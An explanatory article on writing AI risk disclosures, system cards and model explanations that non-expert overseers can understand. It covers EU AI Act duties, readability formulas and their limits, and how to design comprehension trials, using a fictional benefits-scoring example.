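# Making AI explanations and risk disclosures comprehensible to non-expert overseers

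## Who are the non-expert overseers, and what do they need to understand?

A *disclosure* is information that companies and public bodies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems give other people about what those systems do and what can go wrong. Specialists write most disclosures, but many of the people who must act on them have no technical training in AI. A *non-expert overseer* is anyone without that training who must approve, check, question, override or vote on the use of an AI system. Examples include a clerk who can overrule a score, a hospital board that approves a purchase, and a citizen who wants a reason for a refusal. Research on how to write for these readers draws on older experiments in medicine, law and consumer protection, where patients, jurors and borrowers have long had to make decisions from texts written by experts.

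An invented but ordinary case shows the difficulty. A benefits officer in a city welfare department decides whether to approve claims for housing support or send them to an investigator. The city has bought a system that scores each claim from 0 to 100 for the risk that it contains a serious error or a false statement. One claim has a score of 81, with three reasons listed below it: a recent change of address, irregular income and a gap in earlier records. The officer may override the score. Her department tells her in a two-page notice that the score is advisory, that the system can make mistakes and that she should use her judgement. She also has the vendor's document, which is about sixty pages long and covers training data, error metrics and known limitations.

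Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 claims are faulty, and that the system flags 40 of those 50 but also 95 of the 950 sound ones. It sorts 895 claims correctly, so the vendor can truthfully write "about 90 per cent accurate". Yet only 40 of the 135 flagged claims are faulty, fewer than one in three. An officer who reads the 90 per cent as the chance that a flagged claimant has done something wrong will send many honest people to an investigator, even though neither document contains a false sentence. She needs to know what share of flagged claims turn out to be faulty in an office like hers. She also needs to know roughly where the system tends to go wrong (irregular income may mean only that the claimant does casual work) and what information it didn't use, such as a letter in the file that explains the gap.

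### Four kinds of overseer

The officer is one of four kinds of overseer, and the others face different decisions.

| Overseer | Decision | What the person must know for it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with power to override | Accept or reject this output | How often outputs like this one are wrong, in what sort of case, and what information the system lacked |
| Board member or official who approves a system | Buy, launch, continue or stop it | Who tested it and on which people, what its errors cost and who bears them, what should trigger a halt |
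| Affected person | Accept the decision or contest it | That a system played a part, which personal data counted, what different data would have changed, where to complain |
| Legislator or voter | Permit, restrict, fund or forbid a class of systems | Which harms are plausible, how good the evidence for them is, whether developers do what they have promised |

One text will rarely serve all four readers. An error rate averaged over all claimants helps the board but is almost useless to a claimant who wants to know about a single decision. That claimant needs the reasons behind the score, which are of little help to the board in deciding whether to renew the contract. Misreadings also differ in their consequences, since an officer's misunderstanding affects one claim at a time, while an official who misreads a test report before launch exposes every claimant in the city to the same fault.

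Three kinds of text carry most of this information. A *model explanation* is an account, in words, numbers or charts, of why an AI system gave a particular output. The three reasons on the officer's screen are an example. A *system card* is the document that a developer publishes with an AI system to report its tests, risks and safeguards. It developed from the *model card*, a shorter, structured document on one model's uses, performance and limits. The vendor's sixty pages serve much the same purpose as a system card, though a vendor that sells to city governments may never publish them. A *warning* is a short notice, usually at the point of use, that an output may be wrong or that a machine produced it. The sentence about mistakes in the department's notice is a warning.

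### From noticing to using

A disclosure changes a decision only if the reader notices it, opens it, reads it, understands it, believes it to the right degree and then uses it. Losses at each step compound. If each of the six steps lost a fifth of the people who reached it, about 26 in 100 would complete all six.

Communication with the officer can fail at any stage. She may miss the notice among thirty other emails, and the vendor's document may sit in a shared folder that she has no reason to open. If she does open it, she may stop after the first page, or read on without knowing that "specificity 0.90" means the system clears 90 per cent of sound claims. She may dismiss "the system can make mistakes" as boilerplate, or take it so seriously that she ignores the score even when it is right. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting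 it when it is wrong. Even an officer who understands the disclosure and gives it the right weight may accept wrong outputs if she has forty files to close by five o'clock and her supervisor wants a written reason for every override but none for an acceptance.

Plainer wording mainly helps with the fourth step, understanding, and perhaps with the third, since people give up on hard texts. It can do little about a document that nobody opens. In experiments, researchers put a text in front of volunteers and then ask them questions, which takes care of the first three steps. The results therefore probably overstate how well the same text would work in an office. They can also understate it, because a claimant whose rent is at stake may read more carefully than a paid volunteer.

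### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, addresses much of this subject. It calls the developer of a system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of these, including systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits.

For such systems, Article 13 requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and "comprehensible to deployers". The instructions must state the system's purpose, its level of accuracy and the metrics behind that figure, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also state the system's performance for particular groups of people. Covering all of this completely makes it hard to be concise, and Article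 13 does not specify which requirement takes priority. The instructions are also written for the deployer, which in the example is the welfare department, so a document that the department's data team can follow would arguably satisfy Article 13 even if the officer could not understand it.

Article 14 addresses the officer's needs more directly. The provider must supply the system so that the people who oversee it can "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These demands match the last three steps of the chain fairly well. But the provider only has to enable understanding, "as appropriate and proportionate", so it can meet this duty even if the overseers never understand the system. Under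 Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority requirement is useful because rewriting a document doesn't help an officer whose supervisor punishes overrides.

Officials who approve a high-risk system get a different tool, an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that public authorities must complete this assessment before they use the system, as must deployers that use high-risk systems to judge creditworthiness or price insurance. The assessment obliges somebody in the organisation to think about harms before launch, but the person who signs it may not understand the system well.

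Article 26 of the AI Act obliges deployers of Annex III systems to tell affected people that they are subject to one. A recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the notice should mention the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. Under Article 86, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of a decision if it affects them significantly and they consider the effect adverse. The article does not define "meaningful". BEUC, the European consumer organisation, which campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let consumers challenge the decision effectively.

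The other route is data protection law, under which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 on what an explanation must achieve. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The court ruled that the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If a firm claims trade secrecy, it must show the contested material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then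 weighs the interests on both sides.

The ruling sets the most demanding standard of these texts, because its standard depends on what the customer can understand and challenge. But it concerns automated decisions, so it may not cover a benefits decision that an officer makes after weighing a score. Article 86 is broader here because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a system.

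Warnings fall mostly under Article 50. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. The information must come "in a clear and distinguishable manner", at the latest at the first interaction or exposure. In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) adds that a label at the start of a video is not enough if viewers can be expected to miss the beginning. For audiences that include children, notices must be simple and succinct, and should come gradually so that children retain them. Offenders risk fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The ceiling is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

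Legislators and voters depend more on what developers publish, and California and New York have made some of that disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most computation-intensive models to publish a report with each new model, including its intended uses and restrictions. A system card can serve as this report. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, puts similar duties on large developers.

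### Which duties apply today

Several of the European dates have moved. In December 2026 the position is as follows.

| Duty | Reader | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26, for Annex III systems | Deployer, operator, affected person | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Anyone who meets an AI system or certain AI-made content | 2 August 2026 |
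| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect before December 2027 |
| Data protection law, as the Court read it in C-203/22 | Affected person | Already in force |
| California, SB 53 | The public | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The public | 1 January 2027 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation of July 2026, introduced the delay. The European Union attributed it to late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. The regulation did not postpone Article 86. But that article applies only to high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a claimant could rely on it now.

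The benefits officer may wait even longer. The European Union exempted high-risk systems already on the market before the new date unless their design changes significantly, with a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. If her city bought its system in 2025 and the vendor doesn't significantly change the design, the Act won't require anyone to give her department comprehensible instructions until that deadline. For a loan clerk at a private bank with an equally old system, the exemption has no final deadline. An official who scores applications for public permits may never be entitled to such instructions under the Act, because the Digital Omnibus gives these tools as an example of systems outside the high-risk class, though it also warns that their biases can exclude groups from public services.

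None of these laws requires a comprehension test, which checks what readers can correctly answer or do after reading. The articles of the AI Act also don't specify what would prove a text "comprehensible", whether such a test or just a readability score computed from word and sentence length. Article 13 requires the provider to report the accuracy against which it tested the system, but not to test the instructions that explain that accuracy. European medicines law is stricter, since Directive 2001/83/EC requires the leaflet in a box of pills to reflect consultations with the patients meant to read it.

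Article 4 of the AI Act used to oblige organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council judged this too heavy a burden, particularly for smaller firms, and weakened it. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. A reader test could still be introduced through the technical standards for high-risk systems, which are unfinished, or through the European Union guidelines that the amended Act provides for on how to apply Articles 13, 14 and 26.

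## How can one tell whether a reader has understood?

A word processor computes a readability score in a second, whereas a comprehension test takes weeks and needs willing participants.

How to check whether a reader has understood depends on what plain language is. Vecchiato (2022) explains in *Clear, easy, plain, and simple as keywords for text simplification* that some definitions rest on readability formulas and others on advice about wording. The International Plain Language Federation instead defines *plain language* by its outcome, as wording, structure and design that let the intended readers find what they need, understand it and use it. If that definition is right, a readability score only predicts how well readers will do.

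### What the formulas compute

The Flesch-Kincaid formula turns two averages into a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

SMOG, short for Simple Measure of Gobbledygook, needs only a count of long words, meaning words of three or more syllables, in 30 sentences. The grade is 3 plus the square root of that count. For shorter texts, a version published by UNC, the University of North Carolina, scales the count up:

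grade = 3 + √(long words × 30 ÷ sentences)

Suppose the vendor's document in the benefits office contains this passage:

> The system is less accurate for claimants with irregular income because it was trained mainly on records of people in permanent jobs. Officers should therefore check the supporting documents before referring a claim for investigation.

A plain rewrite might run:

> The system makes more mistakes when a person's income goes up and down. It learned mostly from people with steady jobs. Read the papers in the file before you send a claim to an investigator.

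The original has 36 words, 2 sentences, 67 syllables and 9 long words. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 18 + 11.8 × 1.861 − 15.59, or 13.4, which corresponds to the first year of university. Its SMOG grade is 3 + √135, or 14.6. The table gives the same calculations for the rewrite and for a third version, explained under the next heading.

| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Long words | Flesch-Kincaid | SMOG |
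|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 2 | 67 | 9 | 13.4 | 14.6 |
| Original, first sentence cut in two | 35 | 3 | 65 | 9 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| Plain rewrite | 35 | 3 | 48 | 1 | 5.1 | 6.2 |

The rewrite is about eight grades easier by either formula, and most people would probably agree it reads better. But the officer can't learn from either version whether the extra mistakes are honest claims the system flags or faulty claims it misses. She needs to know that before she can weigh a score of 81.

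A grade 9 readability score also doesn't mean that every ninth-grader will understand the text, or that any of them will understand all of it. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, gave 531 US Navy trainees passages from 18 places in training manuals, with every fifth word missing, and asked them to fill the gaps. A passage counted as grade 9 if half of the trainees who read at ninth-grade level filled at least 35 per cent of the gaps correctly. The researchers then fitted the formula to these grades.

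McLaughlin (1969), in *SMOG Grading*, set a stricter standard. He used 390 passages from a book of school reading tests and took the average reading grade of the pupils who answered every question correctly. This is one reason why SMOG tends to give higher grades. He found that the formula was accurate to within about one and a half grades for two texts in three, and that predictions were much worse for samples shorter than 30 sentences. The SMOG figures in the table are based on two or three sentences, so they only illustrate the calculation.

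In Kincaid and colleagues' own results, the error for single passages could be well over the one grade they regarded as their formulas' margin. Sailors' answers placed a passage on rope construction at grade 16.1, but the formula placed it at 11.8. A passage on when to salute belonged at grade 5.8 by the sailors' answers, and the formula placed it at 9.3.

### Lower grades without better understanding

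The middle row of the table shows how easily an editor can improve a score. The edit replaces ", because it was trained" in the original with a full stop and "It was trained". This lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade by two and a half years, although every hard word is still there. It also removes the stated link between the training records and the lower accuracy, so the reader must guess that one explains the other. Kincaid and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, remarking that a reviser can simply cut sentences in two.

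Short words with a technical meaning cause the opposite problem. Suppose a chatbot has a filter to block dangerous requests, and its system card includes the sentence "The filter's recall is low." The sentence has five words and seven syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 2.9, within reach of an eight-year-old. In machine learning, *recall* is the share of the cases a system should catch that it does catch, so the sentence is a warning. A lay reader may think of memory, or of recalls of faulty cars, in which case a low recall sounds like good news. A clearer sentence, "The filter misses many of the dangerous requests that it is meant to stop," has a grade of 6.7. A developer who had to keep the grade low would have a reason to publish the misleading version.

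Readability formulas can also rate a text as harder than people find it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), people gave one summary an average of 4.05 out of 5 for readability, while most formulas rated it at college level or above, probably because it contained terms such as "acute respiratory distress syndrome". Six of the eight traditional formulas tested had correlations below 0.3 with human ratings (1 would be perfect agreement). Belem, Glenn and colleagues analysed 897 judgements in *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) and found that a text's topic and information content strongly shaped how readable people thought it was. Ratings are only opinions, though, and readers can wrongly believe they have understood a text.

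Eye movements are harder to fake. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 638 adults as they read news paragraphs, either in the original or in a version simplified by language teachers. They tested whether a larger drop in a paragraph's difficulty score went with a larger drop in reading effort, meaning less time on each word, more skipped words and fewer glances back. The link was weak, and often indistinguishable from zero, for the traditional formulas, two commercial scoring systems and several large language models. Most of these methods did better when the comparison mixed paragraphs on different subjects, which suggests that they partly measure how hard the topic is.

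That would explain an odd result from the Navy itself. In *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, Duffy and U'Ren (1982) rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test for male recruits. Splitting the sentences lowered the average reading grade from 11.5 to 7.3, and also replacing the hard words lowered it to 5.5. Across five experiments, comprehension barely changed, with one exception. Yet among the eight original passages, recruits tended to give more right answers on those with lower grades. Duffy and U'Ren suggest that a conscientious writer uses short words and sentences but also organises the material well and gives examples. A formula can then identify the good writer's text, but an editor who copies only the short sentences gains little. Their editing was mechanical (no sentence could have more than two phrases), so the result is stronger evidence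 against writing to a score than against skilled rewriting.

### A trial that tested the text and not the reader

Many studies of plain language still score the text without testing whether readers understand it. In *Online Plain Language Tool and Health Information Quality*, Ayre, Bonner and colleagues (2024) ran a careful randomised trial of the Health Literacy Editor, a University of Sydney program that flags long words, uncommon words and passive verbs as the user types. They recruited 211 people in Australia whose work or studies involved health information and asked them to simplify three texts, on dementia, cancer and sciatica, each about 200 words long and written at grade 14. Half received the program and a 30-minute training session, while the others worked as they usually would.

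Among the 181 people in the main analysis, texts from the group with the program averaged a SMOG grade of 9.98, against 12.46 for the control group. The gap is probably larger for people who actually use the program, because the researchers counted anyone who dropped out as having changed nothing. Those who finished the task with the program reached 8.52, but they reported spending about 65 minutes on it, compared with 30 for the control group.

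But the program shows writers their SMOG grade and updates it with every edit, so the trial showed that people can lower the grade when they can see it and know how it is calculated. Two of the investigators, who did not know which group had produced which text, also rated the wording as somewhat better and found that the meaning had mostly survived, which is useful evidence that the writers did not just make crude cuts. The trial did not test whether patients understood the texts about dementia, cancer or sciatica. Ayre and colleagues acknowledge this and say that work with readers is under way. Some of the same researchers had already tested texts at different grades on the public in *The Readability Study* (Mac, Ayre and colleagues, 2024), which belongs with the evidence on plainer wording. A vendor could edit a system card in the same way and truthfully announce that it was two grades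 easier, without knowing whether any overseer understood it better.

### Ways to test a reader

Researchers have several methods for testing comprehension, and each one gives the benefits officer something different to do.

| Test | What the officer would do |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text in view | Choose the share of flagged claims that are faulty from five options, with the notice on her desk |
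| Multiple choice, text removed | Answer the same question after handing the notice back |
| Cloze | Fill in every fifth word of the notice |
| Free recall | Write down everything she remembers from it |
| Teach-back | Explain in her own words what a score of 81 means, as if to a new colleague |
| Inference | Work out something the notice implies but does not state, such as whether most flagged claimants are honest |
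| New case | Decide what to do with an unfamiliar file, in which a letter explains a gap in the records |
| Confidence rating | Say how sure she is of each answer |

Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark and easy to compare, but readers can get them right by luck. With five options, a random guess has a 20 per cent chance of being right. If 44 per cent of readers answer a question correctly, and everyone who does not know the answer guesses at random, then only (0.44 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 30 per cent, knew it. The true figure could be lower, because people who can rule out a wrong option guess better than chance.

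Readers may also answer correctly because they already knew the answer. Duffy and U'Ren cite earlier research in which people who had not seen the passage answered many reading-test questions well above chance. Similarly, an experienced officer who knows from her own files that casual workers often get high scores would pass a question about irregular income whatever the vendor had written. Testers can check for this by giving the questions to some people without the text. If they do nearly as well as the readers, the questions are useless for judging the document.

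Leaving the text in view creates a different problem. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports that in pilot studies for a large trial at Google, participants given long texts could find the sentence containing the answer and copy from it, so the questions tested searching more than understanding. The team switched to short excerpts and, in the main trial, let only half the participants look back at the text.

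A comprehension test also tests memory if readers must answer without the text, and this can change whether a rewrite appears to help. In the Navy experiments, simpler vocabulary made little difference when recruits saw the questions beforehand or could search the passage. But when recruits read each passage without knowing the questions and then answered from memory, weaker readers scored 13 percentage points higher with the simpler version. Part of that gain may have come from easier questions, because Duffy and U'Ren had simplified the vocabulary of the questions too.

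A test should match how the reader will use the document on the job. An officer who reads a two-page notice in training and sees a score of 81 three months later has to rely on memory, so she should be tested without the notice in front of her. If she will be using the vendor's sixty pages, she has to find the right paragraph, so a search task is a fair test as long as nobody reports it as a test of understanding. Testers can record separately whether she found the passage, how long it took and whether she could explain it.

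Cloze tests are hard to rig because nobody has to write the questions. But readers can easily pass them without understanding the text. For example, anyone who speaks English can complete "the filter's recall ___ low" with "is".

Free recall avoids the hints that questions contain, which is why McLaughlin used it to check his formula on 64 university students. Three literacy specialists had listed the ten main ideas in each article, and he counted how many each student mentioned. The method is laborious, and it favours people with good memories who like to talk. It can also reward parroting, since an officer could write "recall is low" on her sheet and earn the mark. Guidroz and colleagues found that many written answers from paid volunteers were too brief to be of any use.

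Doctors use teach-back to check understanding by asking patients to explain instructions in their own words. The method shows when a reader is only repeating the text, because the interviewer can ask what a term such as "recall" means. But it requires an interviewer for every reader and a marking scheme that different interviewers would apply consistently. If a researcher corrects the reader and asks again, as a doctor would, the study tests the conversation as well as the document.

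Inference questions and new cases come closest to what an overseer does. They also require skills that no document supplies, such as arithmetic, so a wrong answer does not always mean the text is at fault. If the system is wrong in every new case, an officer who has merely become suspicious of it will override every score and appear to have understood the text perfectly. The score should therefore be right in half the cases, since the aim is appropriate reliance.

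Confidence ratings alone measure *perceived understanding*, which is how well readers say they have understood. Combined with readers' answers, they also let researchers check *calibration*, the match between how sure readers are and how often they are right. An officer who is unsure of a wrong answer may ask a colleague, but one who is confident in it records it without checking. It is worth collecting both ratings and answers because some rewrites raise confidence more than accuracy.

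### A sound trial of an AI disclosure

Before anybody edits the document, a trial for the benefits office should identify the few facts the officer needs to decide whether to accept or override a score, such as the share of flagged claims that are faulty. The trial's questions should test whether she understands those facts, because the document may contain many others that she could learn without deciding any better.

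Researchers should write the comprehension questions before anyone rewrites the text. Otherwise the editor, who wants the new version to do better, will polish the sentences that the test covers, or the question-writer will borrow phrases from the new text, making it easy for readers to answer by matching words. Guidroz and colleagues guarded against this by writing their questions without seeing the simplified versions, and at least two researchers reviewed each question. All readers should also get the same wording, which they did not in the Navy experiments.

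Officers then receive either the existing document or the new one, at random. The existing document is the right comparison because officers will keep using it if the city changes nothing. Showing that the new document works better than no document, or than an especially bad draft, would not show that it was worth producing.

The readers should be benefits officers. Online panels are cheaper, but their members have no claims to decide and often earn more by finishing quickly. Guidroz and colleagues think this probably lowered scores in all their groups. Panels can also make a text seem clearer than it is. In that study, two-thirds of participants described themselves as extremely confident readers of complex English. For a notice to claimants, the sample must include people who read poorly or in a second language, and recruiters will need to seek them out.

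Researchers should report results for readers with low literacy separately. In the Navy experiment where simpler words raised weaker readers' scores by 13 points, stronger readers gained almost nothing. An average over both groups would have shown roughly half that gain and hidden which readers needed the simpler version. Researchers should measure reading ability before they hand out the documents, so that the documents cannot affect how readers are grouped.

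Last, the city should fix a pass mark in advance. Early readability researchers often took 75 per cent correct on a multiple-choice test as proof of comprehension, and treated 35 to 40 per cent on a cloze test as equivalent. They did not base those figures on the harm a misunderstanding can do. The city might instead require that nine in ten officers know what a flag means, and accept a lower figure for the date of the last software update. A mark for each important question is safer than one for the whole test, because an officer can score 90 per cent overall and still miss the one question where a misunderstanding would send honest people to an investigator. Fixing a pass mark also helps the city avoid the common mistake of being satisfied with a new version because it does better than the old one, even though most readers still fail.

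### How many readers?

The size of a trial depends mostly on how small an improvement it has to detect. Take the simplest design, in which each person reads one version and answers one question, right or wrong. Let p₁ be the share of right answers with the old text and p₂ the share with the new one. The number of people needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

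The 1.96 corresponds to 5 per cent significance, so if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce an apparent difference in one trial in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, so a real difference of the expected size would show up in four trials out of five.

Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent takes 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per version. Detecting a rise from 44 to 48 per cent, close to the average Guidroz and colleagues found across all their subjects, takes 7.84 × 0.496 ÷ 0.0016, or about 2,430. Halving the expected gain roughly quadruples the number of readers needed. A trial with 50 people in each group that finds "no significant difference" is therefore very weak evidence against a modest effect.

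Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because someone who gets one answer right tends to get others right too. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.2 between a person's answers, the 2,430 falls to about 680. Guidroz and colleagues had about 760 people in each of their six groups, and each person answered 8 to 14 questions. Reporting results separately for weak readers raises the number again. If they make up a fifth of the sample, 385 people per version include only 77 of them, far too few to detect a ten-point gain in that group, so researchers must recruit more weak readers.

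No single welfare department has 770 officers to spare, though a national regulator or a vendor with customers in forty cities could find that many. The city can still look for the worst faults more cheaply by asking ten officers, one at a time, to explain the notice. If 30 per cent of all officers would misread "recall", the chance that at least one of the ten will is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. Ten interviews are too few to show that a new version is four points better than the old one, but they can reveal a sentence that should be cut before anyone pays for a trial.

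## Does plainer wording improve understanding?

Plainer wording can improve understanding, usually by a modest amount, but a lower readability score is weak evidence that readers understand more. Mac and colleagues tested the score directly by changing the grade reading level of two health texts and little else.

The team took patient information on sciatica and knee osteoarthritis from UpToDate, a medical reference service, and adjusted it to a SMOG grade of 14. They then made versions at grades 12, 10 and 8 by shortening sentences, swapping long words for short ones and turning some passages into bullet points. They kept the amount of content, the key messages and the tone the same, and added no pictures. In 2023, each of 2,235 Australian adults read both texts at one of the four grades and answered 14 questions about the two conditions.

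The average score was 9.0 for the grade 8 version, 9.1 for grade 10, 8.9 for grade 12 and 9.1 for grade 14. After adjusting for differences such as age, education and prior knowledge, the researchers found that readers of the grade 8 version scored 0.08 of a point higher than readers of the grade 14 version. Given the margin of error, the true advantage could be about a third of a point at most.

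The easier versions did not help weaker readers either. A short test with an invented medicine label classified 28 per cent of participants as having low *health literacy*, the ability to find, understand and use health information. These participants scored about two points below those with high health literacy, and the easier versions did not narrow the gap.

Participants probably learned something from the texts, because their average score on eight of the questions rose from 3.3 before reading to about 4.5 afterwards. This makes it less likely that the four groups scored equally only because the questions were poor. If the easiest version had taught its readers a quarter more than the hardest, they would have finished about 0.3 of a point ahead. With more than 550 people in each group, the trial would very probably have detected that difference.

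Readers did not find the simplified versions easier to read, rating all four versions between 5.6 and 5.8 out of 7 for ease of reading. One likely reason is that the original was not very hard. UpToDate had written it for patients, so it was presumably already in a sensible order, with the difficult ideas explained. SMOG also counts "exercise" and "medicine" as long words, although almost everyone understands them. Duffy and U'Ren's mechanical edits for Navy recruits had failed in much the same way.

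Text at a grade 5 or 6 reading level, which a US health agency recommends for people with low health literacy, might help where grade 8 text did not. The participants also came from an online panel, nearly all of them spoke English at home, and few had a personal reason to care about sciatica.

### What else changes in a rewrite

Several earlier trials found that people understood simplified health documents better. Mac and colleagues point out that the researchers had often changed much more than the reading grade level. In one trial, a consent form at grade 10 did better than one at grade 12, but its writers had also changed the content and added diagrams and tables.

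A more recent study of a consent form has the same problem and some others. In *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*, Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues (2024) rewrote four sections of a form for a colorectal cancer trial, lowering the Flesch-Kincaid grade from 12.3 to 8.2. After each version, 192 adults in the US state of Georgia answered 15 true-or-false questions. They averaged 9.15 correct answers with the original and 10.53 with the rewrite. Allowing for lucky guesses, the share of answers they knew rose from about 22 to 40 per cent.

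That would be a large gain, but the study cannot show that the wording produced it. Everyone read the original first and answered the same questions again after the rewrite, so by then they already knew about the cancer trial and what the test would ask. Feinberg and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend varying the order in future. The size of the gain is also uncertain. The average scores for the four sections add up to the reported total for the original, 9.15, but to only 9.69 for the rewrite, which would make the gain about half a point.

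The rewrite also removed content. The section on the purpose of the trial shrank from 416 words to 203, partly because it now explains the two drugs in much less detail. That probably does most patients no harm, but the new section also leaves out the tumour biopsy, the two scans and the blood samples. Two cancer specialists judged the rewrite accurate and complete, and another part of the full form may cover these procedures. Even so, someone who read only the new section would know less about what taking part involves.

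A comprehension test can miss that a fact was removed if no question covers it. An editor who cut the vendor's warning about irregular income would make the document easier to read but leave the benefits officer worse informed.

### Clauses inside clauses

*What did I sign?* (Martínez, Mollica and colleagues, 2021) compared contract language with plain English translations of the same content. People remembered and understood less of the contract language. Clauses nested inside other clauses harmed recall more than passive verbs did, although writing guides often warn against passives and editing software often flags them.

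*Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) followed this up with two experiments on 184 people. Nested clauses again reduced recall more than the other features did. According to MIT News, the researchers also compared about 3.5 million words of contracts with other writing, including film scripts, newspaper articles and academic papers. The contracts had strikingly high proportions of nested clauses, rare words and passive verbs.

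A nested clause interrupts another clause before it is complete. For example, a contract sentence from the 2022 study, quoted in the University of Texas' *Readable Contracts, part 2*, begins "In the event that any payment or benefit by the Company" and then opens a bracket about all such payments and benefits. The reader has to remember the payment while waiting to learn what happens to it.

Suppose that the welfare department's notice contains this sentence:

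> An officer must, if a claimant who has moved house in the past year disputes the score, check the file by hand.

An editor could untangle it:

> If a claimant disputes the score and has moved house in the past year, an officer must check the file by hand.

In the first version, 14 words separate "must" from "check", and eight of those words separate "claimant" from "disputes", so the officer has to keep two unfinished statements in mind at once. Both versions have 22 words and 26 syllables, which gives them the same Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6.9. A department that checked only the score would have no reason to prefer the second.

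One could object that contracts are hard because the law is hard, in which case better syntax would not help much. The same three researchers therefore tested people who already know the law. They recruited 105 lawyers, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. MIT News gives the results for recall:

| Readers | Legal style | Plain style |
|---|---|---|
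| Lay people | 38 per cent | 45 to 50 per cent |
| Lawyers | 45 per cent | Over 50 per cent |

Lawyers did better than lay people, so legal knowledge helps. But lawyers also remembered more of the plain version than of the legal one, so unfamiliar legal ideas were not the only obstacle. Lay people given the plain version did about as well as lawyers given the legal one.

The lawyers also preferred the plain contracts and rated them as no less enforceable, though these ratings cannot show how a court would read a particular clause.

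In the doctoral thesis *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity*, Martínez (2024) attributes much of the difficulty of legal writing to working memory, because readers have to remember the first half of a sentence until they reach the second. Martínez also reports that people wrote in a more convoluted style when asked to draft an official law than when asked to draft an unofficial text with equally complex content, so the content did not require that style. Martínez suggests that the style signals authority.

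In *What did I sign?*, plain wording helped experienced and inexperienced readers about equally. People with less language experience understood less overall, but the researchers found no sign that legal style hurt their comprehension more than that of other readers. A plain version would therefore raise both groups' scores without closing the gap between them.

### Technical terms, bullet points and background

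A *plain language summary* is a short account of a technical document, written for people outside the field. Medical publishers have produced them for years. Stoll, Kerwer and colleagues reviewed 90 publications, including 17 sets of guidelines, in *Plain language summaries* (2022). Recommended lengths ranged from 50 to 750 words, and one publication allowed no more than 2 per cent jargon. But only eight of the studies compared different versions of a summary, and the reviewers found no experimental support for most of the rules.

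Some of the same researchers had run two large experiments to fill part of that gap. In *How to Put It Plainly?*, Kerwer, Stoll and colleagues (2021) tested summaries of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. About 4,500 German-speaking adults took part, with roughly equal numbers from three levels of schooling. Each person read two summaries and then answered multiple-choice questions on a separate page. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

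| Change to the summary | With the change | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday words instead of technical terms | 68.8 | 63.6 |
| Technical terms with a glossary at the end | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Bullet points and similar formatting, simple summaries | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| Bullet points and similar formatting, complex summaries | 67.1 | 67.8 |
| A passage on how the original studies measured things | 65.8 | 63.6 |
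| A short note on what a meta-analysis is | 45.9 | 35.5 |
| A longer note instead of the short one, simple summaries | 76.1 | 72.0 |
| A longer note instead of the short one, complex summaries | 64.8 | 70.1 |

The questions behind the row on the short note asked what the researchers had done. All the others asked about the summary's main message.

Replacing technical terms with everyday wording, such as "feeling safe in relationships" instead of "secure attachment", raised the share of correct answers by five percentage points. The result had borderline statistical significance, but Kerwer and colleagues counted it as a success, apparently because they had predicted the direction in advance. The difference between replacing the terms and explaining them in a glossary was clearer.

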